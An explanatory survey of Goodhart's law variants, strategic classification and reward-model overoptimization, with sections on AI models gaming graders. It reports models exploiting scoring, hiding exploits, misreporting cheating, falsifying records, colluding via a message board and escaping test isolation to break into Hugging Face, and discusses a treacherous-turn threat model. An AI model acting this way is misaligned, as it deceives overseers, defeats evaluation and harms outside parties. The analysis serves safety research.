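Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with a different goal, which Garrabrant calls W. The agent knows that the designer is optimizing U as a proxy for V. V and W depend on the same limited resources, so more of one tends to mean less of the other. The agent tries to make high values of U coincide with high values of W, so that a designer who chooses a high U gets W instead of V.

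The agent doesn't have to change many options to do this. Suppose a designer funds the highest-scoring of 1,000 grant applications. An agent who can place one worthless application just above the rest decides which one gets funded, even though the correlation between score and merit barely changes.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide these failures by whether the designer gives the agent an incentive to raise the proxy U. When there is such an incentive, they call the result a cobra effect. Otherwise the agent is pursuing a goal it already had, and their example of this is a form of Campbell's law.

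### Campbell's law with coin flips

In the Campbell's-law case, the agent acts first. It knows that the designer's proxy is U = V + X, as before, and uses its own metric, W · X, to narrow down the states the designer will choose from.

For example, let V, X and W be independent fair coin flips, each with value +1 or −1. The agent keeps only the states in which X and W have the same sign.

| Error X | Agent's goal W | Does the agent keep it? | U if V = 1 | U if V = −1 |
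|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | No | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | No | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | Yes | 0 | −2 |

W is still +1 only half the time in the remaining states, so the filter alone gains the agent nothing. But a designer who wants the highest proxy value picks a state with U = 2. That requires a positive error, and every remaining state with a positive error has W = +1. Without the filter, W would average 0 across the states with U = 2. Milder selection helps the agent less. If the designer accepts any state with U of at least 0, W averages 1/3.

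Suppose a recruitment agency draws up a shortlist for a company that hires by test score. The agency wants its friends to get the jobs, and it knows which candidates the test overrates. It shortlists friends whom the test overrates and strangers whom the test underrates. Half the people on the list are friends, the same share as among all candidates, so the list looks fair, but the top scorers are all friends.

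So far the company has lost nothing, because its hires are as able as they would have been without the filter. Harm requires V and W to compete, which Manheim and Garrabrant's formulas for this case don't include. If each unit of W offsets one unit of V for the designer, the designer gets V − W. At U = 2, V − W averages 1 without the filter and 0 with it. A random state also gives 0 on average, so the agent has canceled the whole benefit of selection.

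Manheim and Garrabrant point out that W and the agent's metric are uncorrelated across all states and become correlated only among the states the designer selects. This holds only if the error has a mean of zero, though they state it for any normally distributed error.

### Cobra effects

The name "cobra effect" comes from a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. In the formal version, the reward changes the agent's goal from W to W + U.

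In a normal cobra effect, the agent intervenes on a cause of U that the designer ignored, perhaps because it had never varied. Suppose catching a wild cobra costs a hunter 3 coins, breeding one costs 1 coin, and the reward is 4. The hunter profits by 1 coin on each wild cobra and 3 on each bred one. Before the reward, nobody bred cobras, so a count of dead cobras would have accurately measured how many had disappeared from the wild. Changing the reward does not solve the problem. A higher reward raises both profits equally, and a reward between 1 and 3 coins makes only breeding profitable.

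The same act can be a causal or an adversarial failure, depending on whether the designer or another agent performs it. In the example of metric manipulation, the teacher who altered marks was the designer, so the failure was causal. If an education authority pays the teacher according to the marks, the teacher is the other agent and the failure is a cobra effect.

In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent responds to the incentive by selecting. Suppose a college admits students by exam score, and ability and luck have equal variances. A student of average ability who takes the exam ten times and reports only the best result will report 1.54 on average. The college would use the shrinkage formula to estimate this student's ability as 0.77, when the true value is 0. The retakes change neither the student's ability nor the way the exam works.

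Yet if every student took the exam ten times, the college would be better off than before. All the scores would rise by about the same amount, and a student's best result out of ten varies less by luck than a single result. The harm comes from some students retaking the exam while others can't or don't.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification, in which people change their features in response to a known decision rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to predict success, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

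"Strategic Classification" models classification as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects each set of features. The Contestant starts with features x and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y), which both players know. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant whose original features would be rejected will change them if some accepted set costs less than 2 to reach. The Jury wants its decisions to match the correct decisions for the original features.

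Suppose the school wants families that started with more than 50 books, and that a book costs 0.04. Families will then buy up to 49 books to get a place. A pass mark of 51 would admit every family that started with at least two books. With a pass mark of 100, only families that started with more than 50 books will buy enough to pass, so the school admits exactly the families it wants.

But this accuracy costs the qualified families money. A family that starts with 51 books has to spend 1.96 on more books, almost as much as the place is worth. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) cites earlier work on this cost, and on the unfairness when some people can game a rule more easily than others. For example, if some families can buy books at half price, a pass mark of 100 admits any of them that starts with at least one book.

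Hardt and colleagues prove that raising the pass mark works in general for separable costs, which have the form c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)). The cost of buying books has this form. Contestants who change their features will choose the lowest-cost features that the Jury accepts, so the Jury can replace any rule with a pass mark on the cost scale without affecting who gets in. It only has to try different pass marks on a sample of labeled cases and keep the best one.

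This method comes close to the best possible accuracy, even if the correct decisions follow a pattern that no efficient algorithm could learn. That accuracy may still be poor. For example, if changing features costs nothing, every rule accepts either everyone or nobody. For general costs, even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so no known efficient algorithm can do it in all cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) places the game in a wider class of problems in which a prediction affects the data it is about.

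Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the method's assumptions about how hard gaming is were partly wrong.

### Gaming and improvement

In this game, every change of features counts as gaming, even if the child reads the new books. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) separates gaming from improvement by treating each response as an intervention in a causal graph.

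Their example is a company that screens programmers by their contributions to open-source software. If people contribute more because they are already skilled, extra contributions raise the proxy but not the goal. If contributing teaches people to program, extra contributions raise both. Miller and colleagues define improvement as the average change in V when people respond to the rule. A rule incentivizes improvement if this change is positive and gaming if it is not.

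A proxy that has no effect on the goal can still lead to improvement. Suppose that study increases skill, skill increases contributions, and the company looks only at contributions. An applicant can add a to study and b to contributions, and benefits by b. The best response depends on the cost:

| Cost to the applicant | Added study a | Added contributions b | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5a² + 0.5b² | 0 | 1 | 0 |
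| 0.625a² − 0.75ab + 0.625b² | 0.75 | 1.25 | +0.75 |
| 0.625a² + 0.75ab + 0.625b² | −0.75 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

In the second row, contributing takes less effort after studying, so the applicant does more of both. In the third, time spent contributing leaves less time for studying, so skill falls. The causal graph is the same in all three cases, so a designer who knows only the graph cannot predict whether the rule will help.

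Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule that reliably causes improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes. Suppose a designer had a general procedure for finding such rules, and knew that A and B were directly linked but not which caused the other. The designer could use the procedure to look for a rule that improves B when people can change only A. If A causes B, such a rule exists (under a mild assumption that some change in A would raise B). If B causes A, no such rule exists and the procedure must report failure. Either way, the designer learns the direction of causation, which observational data generally cannot reveal.

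The proof does not rule out good incentives, because designers can run experiments. *Gaming Helps!* proposes using people's strategic behavior as a source of experiments. A decision-maker who doesn't know which features matter can watch how people respond to a rule and learn which changes affect the outcome.

### Two meanings of "adversarial" for a trained policy

The word "adversarial" can describe two kinds of AI policy. One kind has no aim beyond reward. Training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, including any that score highly because of a flaw in the reward model. The policy may contain no representation of the reward model or of the people who built it, even though the result can look like an opponent searching for weaknesses. In the formula for the cobra effect, W is zero before the reward arrives, and the agent's whole goal is U.

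The other kind of policy has its own goal and models the evaluator. It predicts what the evaluator will check and acts to pass the check, because passing serves its goal. Garrabrant's example is a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system does what people want during training, while it is too weak to take over, and then pursues its own goal once it is strong enough. In this example, U is good behavior in training, V is permanently good behavior, and W is whatever the system does once it is strong enough.

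A policy that seeks only reward will exploit a flaw whenever it finds one, so a designer who measures V during training can see the gap between U and V. A policy with its own goal may score well on both until it has an opportunity to act on that goal, so good training results are weaker evidence about such a policy.

Gao and colleagues discussed adversarial Goodhart as active manipulation. They thought their policies, which had up to 6 billion parameters, were not powerful enough for it. They warned that the regular trends in their results might not hold once models became capable of it.

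Modeling the evaluator and having a separate goal do not have to occur together. A policy could reason in detail about how a grader works and still want nothing except a high grade. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe four levels of exploitation:

- At the feature level, a policy exaggerates surface traits such as length or politeness.
- At the representation level, it takes shortcuts that the evaluator cannot tell from sound work, such as a guessed answer with invented reasoning.
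- At the evaluator level, it treats the judge as something to manipulate.
- At the environment level, it changes the tests, tools or records through which people observe it.

These levels describe what a policy exploits, but not what its goal is. A policy that tampers with its tests may still be seeking only reward.

### Models that exploit graders and tests

Evaluators documented many cases in 2025 and 2026. One of the clearest early accounts is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. METR found that OpenAI's o3 eventually exploited the scoring in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, possibly because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder,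 and the software around the model was different.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week replication in which o3 exploited the scoring in all 10 runs. Clearer instructions did not help, but a "more situational instruction" reduced the number to 3 of 10. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, even with so few runs. Both results fit a policy that seeks a high score and is sensitive to how a task is presented, so a separate goal isn't needed to explain them.

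The problem had become worse by June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives the estimate as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The model had exploited the evaluator's proxy so often that METR could not measure its time horizon reliably.

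According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model also extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide that it had done so. Concealment suggests that a model takes the evaluator into account. But hiding an exploit protects the score, so concealment is only weak evidence that the model has any goal beyond the score.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behavior in its cybersecurity tests. *OpenAI models escaped a cyber test* reports, citing OpenAI's own documentation, that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12 percent of samples. When UK AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said it was allowed. UK AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding, in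 which case a cheating rate overstates how often models knowingly break the rules.

Models that reason about an evaluator can also be wrong about it. When another evaluator, Apollo Research, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to work out what the test was for and adapt its behavior. Forkast reports that in about 70 percent of these samples, the model was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, so its strategy failed. This is evidence that the model represents its evaluator, though not accurately.

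### The Hugging Face incident

In the most serious case, in July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to cheat on the assigned tasks as a primary cause. The main model involved was an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

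Much of this behavior fits a policy that seeks only reward. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced them. The agents also had little chance of succeeding honestly in the evaluation. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

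But the agents also reasoned about the grader, a behavior OpenAI calls metagaming. Most of them had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They had read a public description of the evaluation and believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. Some continued for days, trying to satisfy this check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include the check, so the extra work could not raise their scores.

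This mistake shows that the agents were optimizing their own idea of the proxy, which differed from the real one. A policy that had only learned which actions earned reward on this evaluation would have had no reason to continue. The agents must have been using a model of the evaluator, which Gao and colleagues had not expected of their much smaller policies in 2022.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' motives using about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the grader worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

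The agents also tried to make their cheating look legitimate, and some attempted to falsify records of their actions. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified output, though the examples the investigators saw were trial runs that were easy to notice. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They usually targeted the automatic grader, which suggests that they were trying to pass the evaluation and had no larger plan to hide.

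Some behavior is harder to explain as each agent seeking its own reward. A few agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the grader for the others. OpenAI also found agents that had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and information for the group. These agents had adopted a goal other than raising their own scores, which is some evidence that the policy had a goal of its own. But the group's main project was still to pass the evaluation, and OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began because the agents generalized from training in which they were supposed to work together.

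Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

Evidence of a hidden long-term goal, as in Garrabrant's treacherous turn, is much weaker. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally some months before the incident. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains. But METR found no evidence of agents pursuing long-term power, according to Meyers in *Akerman Intelligence*. A model with such a goal might be hard to detect, because it would have good reason not to cheat on a test where people could catch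 it.

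## Which variants explain overoptimization in reward models

Gao and colleagues were the first to try to divide measured overoptimization among the four variants. They attributed the shortfall that appears from the start to regressional Goodhart, and most of the later decline to extremal Goodhart. Their experiment measures the total shortfall well, but the division rests on assumptions that only later work has begun to test.

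### The scaling experiment

The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues set aside 10 percent of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

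Results for a single question are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 samples. Among 100 samples, the top answer was a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold reward rose to 0.55.

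Averaged over many questions, the gold reward follows smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let V be the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The fitted curves are

V = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

V = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 samples. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

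Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 under best-of-n sampling. V peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples, and returns to its starting value at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. Halving β would double the height of the peak and move it to d = 4.

### How Gao and colleagues assigned the shortfall

The proxy score rose roughly in a straight line with d. If its slope were 1.5 in this example, the gap between proxy and goal would split as follows:

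| d | Proxy U | Goal V | Gap from the linear term | Gap from the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap in the linear term to regressional Goodhart, because normally distributed noise makes the goal rise at a fixed fraction of the proxy's rate. They attribute the bend, which β controls, mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the policy moves towards answers that the reward model's training data did not cover. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which is consistent with this explanation if larger models extrapolate better.

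They expected causal effects to look the same as regressional ones in their data. They expected no adversarial effects from policies this weak.

### Problems with the assignment

The size of the linear gap depends on how the scores are scaled. After the experiments, Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy so that it predicted the gold model's preferences as accurately as possible. If the two scores are then in the same units, the rescaling has already shrunk the noisy proxy scores. Independent normal noise should then leave no gap, so any remaining linear gap would need another explanation.

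For reinforcement learning, the split also depends on the unit of distance. Switching between natural and base-2 logarithms when calculating KL divergence multiplies d by a constant. Because the formula contains log d, this moves part of the shortfall from one term to the other, even though the policy and its answers haven't changed.

For the same reward models, α changed with model size under best-of-n sampling, but a single α fitted every size under reinforcement learning. If the linear term measured noise in the reward model, we would expect it to depend on size in the same way under both methods.

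The bend also has more than one possible cause. The fall in gold reward rules out simple, normally distributed noise but not heavy-tailed noise. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in other reward models, which makes heavy-tailed noise a less likely explanation. Noise that is larger for some answers than for others remains a good candidate.

With best-of-n sampling, it is hard to tell whether overoptimization is regressional or extremal. The selected answers come from the same kind of policy that wrote the reward model's training data, but they are so rare among its outputs that the data include few like them. If the reward model makes larger errors on these answers, one could describe the result as unequal noise, which is regressional, or as a failure of extrapolation, which is extremal. The overoptimization curve would look the same in either case.

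Gao and colleagues treat causal Goodhart differently from Garrabrant. They write that if informativeness drives both length and quality, selecting for length does not improve answers, but this is true only of forcing answers to be longer. By Garrabrant's test, reinforcement learning can therefore produce a causal failure, but best-of-n sampling cannot.

Comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling at equal proxy scores might reveal causal effects. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, as it would if the policy had found ways to raise its score without improving its answers. But it later reached a higher peak in gold reward than best-of-n sampling did, which causal Goodhart does not predict.

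Some indirect evidence suggests that adversarial effects were absent. A policy with 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap as the one with 1.2 billion, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If exploiting the proxy had required skill, the larger policy should have done more of it. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

The gold model may also share the proxies' errors, because it is a neural network with the same kind of architecture. If both overrate confident answers, both scores rise and the experiment records an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated, and that their setup misses any difference between the labels and what people want. The experiment could also show a decline where people would see none, if the gold model underrates good but unfamiliar answers.

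### Repeating the experiment with more data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. They asked how the highest achievable gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, M.

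Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Comparisons reveal nothing about answers that do not appear in them, and M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. With a KL budget of K, the gain over the starting policy can therefore be at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit only from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

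The limit holds even if the reward model makes the best possible use of its data. The proxy would then equal the expected value of the goal given the labels, so the goal would level off but not fall as the proxy rose. A shortage of data alone can therefore explain a plateau, but a decline requires a further cause, such as a reward model that gives high scores to answers it has little information about.

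In the experiment, the peak gold reward grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, log M explained 99.0 percent, and a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. The advantage of √(log M) over log M was clearer with the larger proxies. The pattern held even though the gold scores were visibly skewed on the four prompts whose distributions the researchers examined.

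The peak followed roughly the same pattern for proxies trained on noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. The pattern therefore does not depend on clean labels.

However, the design does not separate noise from coverage. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000, so a larger dataset both averaged out more noise and covered more kinds of prompt. Their second optimization method, a stand-in for reinforcement learning, only reweighted the same 8,192 answers, so neither method could show a causal failure.

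*RePO* (2025) fits Gao and colleagues' scaling law to a method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward and replaces the KL divergence with a measure of how strongly the policy separates preferred answers from rejected ones. The law fits well here too. Because the same curve describes overoptimization in such different methods, it cannot be used to identify the cause.

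### Predictions that separate the variants

The variants make different predictions about experiments that change something other than the amount of optimization.

| Variant | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Much of the error is specific to one reward model | Score the chosen outputs with a second proxy whose errors are independent |
| Extremal | Errors grow where training data are thin | Label the policy's own outputs and retrain the reward model |
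| Causal | A feature goes with quality in sampled outputs, but adding it does not improve them | Compare sampling outputs that have the feature with editing it in |
| Adversarial | The policy's behavior depends on what it knows about the grader | Change the policy's beliefs about the grader |

### A second proxy

Suppose that two proxies each equal the goal plus an error, that the goal and both errors have variance 1, and that a designer uses the first proxy to pick the best of 1,000 options. On average, the chosen option scores 4.58 on the first proxy, but its goal value is 2.29. If the two errors are independent, its score on the second proxy averages 2.29, the same as the goal value. If the errors share half of their variance, that score averages 3.44, so the second proxy exposes only half of the first proxy's overestimate.

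Lambert describes an early version of this test, in which Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimized a policy against one model and scored the policy with both. The two models were the same size and were trained on different labels from the same source. A difference between their scores therefore reveals errors due to the particular sample of labels, but not flaws common to both models.

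More recent tests use judges from different developers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies on rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one. It compares the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which must all agree on each criterion. The prompts, rubrics and scoring formula stay the same, so a gap between the two scores comes from the judges.

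*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports an experiment with a panel of frontier models. During training with a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited rose from 39 to 65 percent. If the noise were equal and normally distributed, error would make up a constant share of the gains, so the rise suggests another mechanism or unequal noise.

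A strong judge showed no such rise, but judges who did not use the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts. The rubric itself was flawed, and a second judge using the same rubric cannot detect the flaw.

A policy can also learn outputs that fool the gold judge. In another experiment covered by the review, policies trained with reasoning judges did so, and reached an 89.6 percent win rate in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark scored by a language model. *Rubric Dropout* used a stronger gold judge from a different model family and found that the gap between it and the training judge widened from 29 to as much as 44 percent on a set of hard medical questions. The paper concedes that the gold judge's errors might have changed with the policy.

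### Fresh labels on the policy's outputs

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of fresh labels. Suppose a developer divides reinforcement learning into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold reward increases by βd log k. The gain comes entirely from the term they associate with extremal Goodhart, and regressional Goodhart is unaffected.

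Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive at that divergence if each round restarted from the original policy.

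Using the labels from all rounds worked best, but that also gave the reward model more data. Using only the newest labels kept the amount of data the same and also prevented the collapse, which suggests that much of the original decline came from outputs that the first reward model had not been trained to score. This result is the best evidence for Gao and colleagues' extremal reading, although fresh labels would also correct a reward model that had learned to score padding highly.

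Improvement slowed after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Gains that follow log k would slow in roughly this way, because log k grows by 0.69 in the second round, 0.41 in the third and 0.29 in the fourth. But Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, the policy did not recover from earlier overoptimization. Their rounds were full training runs rather than short steps, so the formula may still hold for more frequent relabeling.

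### Sampling a feature and training for it

Reber and colleagues introduced double rewriting, a method that measures how a feature affects a reward model's score. A full test for causal Goodhart would also compare what happens to the goal when a developer samples outputs that have the feature with what happens when training produces the feature.

The closest experiment is in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026). They added a bonus of 0.5 to a language-model judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen irrelevant feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a particular format. Since they knew the bonus, they could track the score with and without it. They tested each feature on instruction following and on medical questions, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus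 in six of the eight runs.

They also measured how often each feature occurred in successful answers during the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation. An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. In the instruction-following runs, features with higher odds ratios led to earlier exploitation:

| Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
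|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

In the medical runs, exploitation also started earlier when the odds ratio was higher, at step 460 for a ratio of 0.57, step 91 for 0.91 and step 68 for 1.02. One likely reason is that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including any irrelevant feature it happens to contain.

The result for certain words resembles a causal failure. Early in training, answers with those words were slightly more likely to succeed, so selecting such answers would probably have done no harm. After training with the bonus, the policy scored 27.3 on a separate instruction-following benchmark, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without the bonus. Best-of-n sampling against the same biased score would show whether selection alone also lowers quality.

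### What the policy believes about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents describe both parties because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that its developer wanted the same thing.

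The researchers applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

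The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Noise in a reward model, limited training data or a non-causal feature would not explain why the same model acts differently after learning something new about the grader. Gao and colleagues assumed that adversarial effects were absent, which may have been right for their policies but would be an unsafe assumption for models like the late checkpoint.

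Adversarial Goodhart requires the model to have a separate goal, and the method does not show that it has one. Højmark and colleagues note that the result would be the same whether the model pursued a high grade for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### The same labels with other definitions

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, a paper from June 2026, applies the four labels to exploits by coding agents but does not run tests of this kind. It classifies faked outputs and hollow implementations, which pass the tests without doing the work, as extremal. It classifies exploiting loopholes in the task's wording as causal, and reading the checking program to extract the expected answers as adversarial.

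These labels depend on definitions that differ from Garrabrant's. The paper counts a failure as extremal if optimizing past some threshold makes the result worse, which would cover a decline in gold reward from any cause. It counts a failure as adversarial if an optimizer actively exploits the gap between proxy and goal, even if it has no goal of its own. Under Garrabrant's definitions, a hollow implementation could be a causal failure if it disappeared when the developer only sampled passing programs. An agent that extracted the answers just to pass would not be adversarial.

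## Remedies for noise and for extrapolation

Remedies for noise either make the proxy more accurate or reduce reliance on its noisiest scores. Remedies for extrapolation either keep the policy's outputs within the range where the reward model is accurate or train the reward model on the outputs the policy now produces.

### More and better labels

The most direct way to reduce noise is to collect more judgments. If one judgment in five is wrong, the majority of three labelers is wrong about 10 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 6 percent. These figures assume that labelers make mistakes independently. If most of them like flattery, a larger panel will choose the flattering answer more often.

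Labeling new pairs also exposes the reward model to more kinds of answer. Gao and colleagues compared four passes over the same comparisons with one pass over four times as many. The extra passes did not change the gold reward, while the extra data improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons withstand optimization equally well, so a developer may be able to trade model size against data. But adding data brings diminishing returns, as Aouad and colleagues found.

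It might also help to have labelers record how strongly they prefer one answer to another, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) suggests. Ordinary comparisons record only which answer is better, and the paper argues that this lets large errors in the scores remain after training.

### Shrinking noisy scores

Shrinkage pulls each score towards the average, and pulls the noisiest scores hardest. To apply it, the designer estimates how much the true values vary and how noisy each score is, then picks the option with the highest shrunken score. Shrinkage can change which option is picked only when some scores are noisier than others, as in the simulation by Banerjee and colleagues.

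When the noise is not normal, the designer needs the full Bayesian estimate, which is the expected value of the goal given everything known about the error. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which the goal V is standard normal and the proxy U is always off by exactly 10, up or down with equal probability. An option with U = 11 must have V = 1, because V = 21 is practically impossible. By the same reasoning, an option with U = −8 has V = 2 and is the better choice. The shrinkage formula would still rank the option with U = 11 higher.

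Demski and Garrabrant argue that the calculation this remedy requires is often infeasible, and that its answer is trustworthy only if the designer's assumptions allow for what is true. For example, someone who believed that the errors above were normally distributed would confidently pick the wrong option.

Developers of reward models often estimate the noise from the disagreement between several models, which misses any error the models share. Suppose that V and the error both have variance 1, but half of the error variance is common to all the models. Developers would then estimate an error variance of only 0.5. For the best of 1,000 options, which scores 4.58 on average, they would forecast a V of 3.06, while the true average is 2.29.

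### Averaging several reward models

Suppose that J reward models have errors with the same variance σ², and that the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the error of the averaged score:

Var( average error ) = σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance falls as 1/J, because some models' overestimates offset other models' underestimates. Errors that all the models share don't offset each other, so the variance approaches ρσ² rather than zero as J grows.

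The table shows the expected V of the option a designer picks from 1,000 by the highest averaged score, when V and each model's error have variance 1. A perfect proxy would give 3.24.

| Number of reward models | V of the chosen option, independent errors | V of the chosen option, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.56 |
| 25 | 3.18 | 2.63 |
| Unlimited | 3.24 | 2.65 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a more general result for training with a KL penalty. A policy trained to the exact optimum on the average of n reward models falls short of one trained on the true goal by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' scores for each answer are independent draws whose expected value is the true score. It therefore doesn't cover errors that the models share, and the researchers leave systematic bias to future work.

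How much averaging helps therefore depends on how different the models are. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed. A larger reward model supplied the gold reward. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single reward model by up to about 30 percent, and by up to about 75 percent when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, however, optimizing the plain average still led to overoptimization, probably partly because all five models had learned from the same wrong labels.

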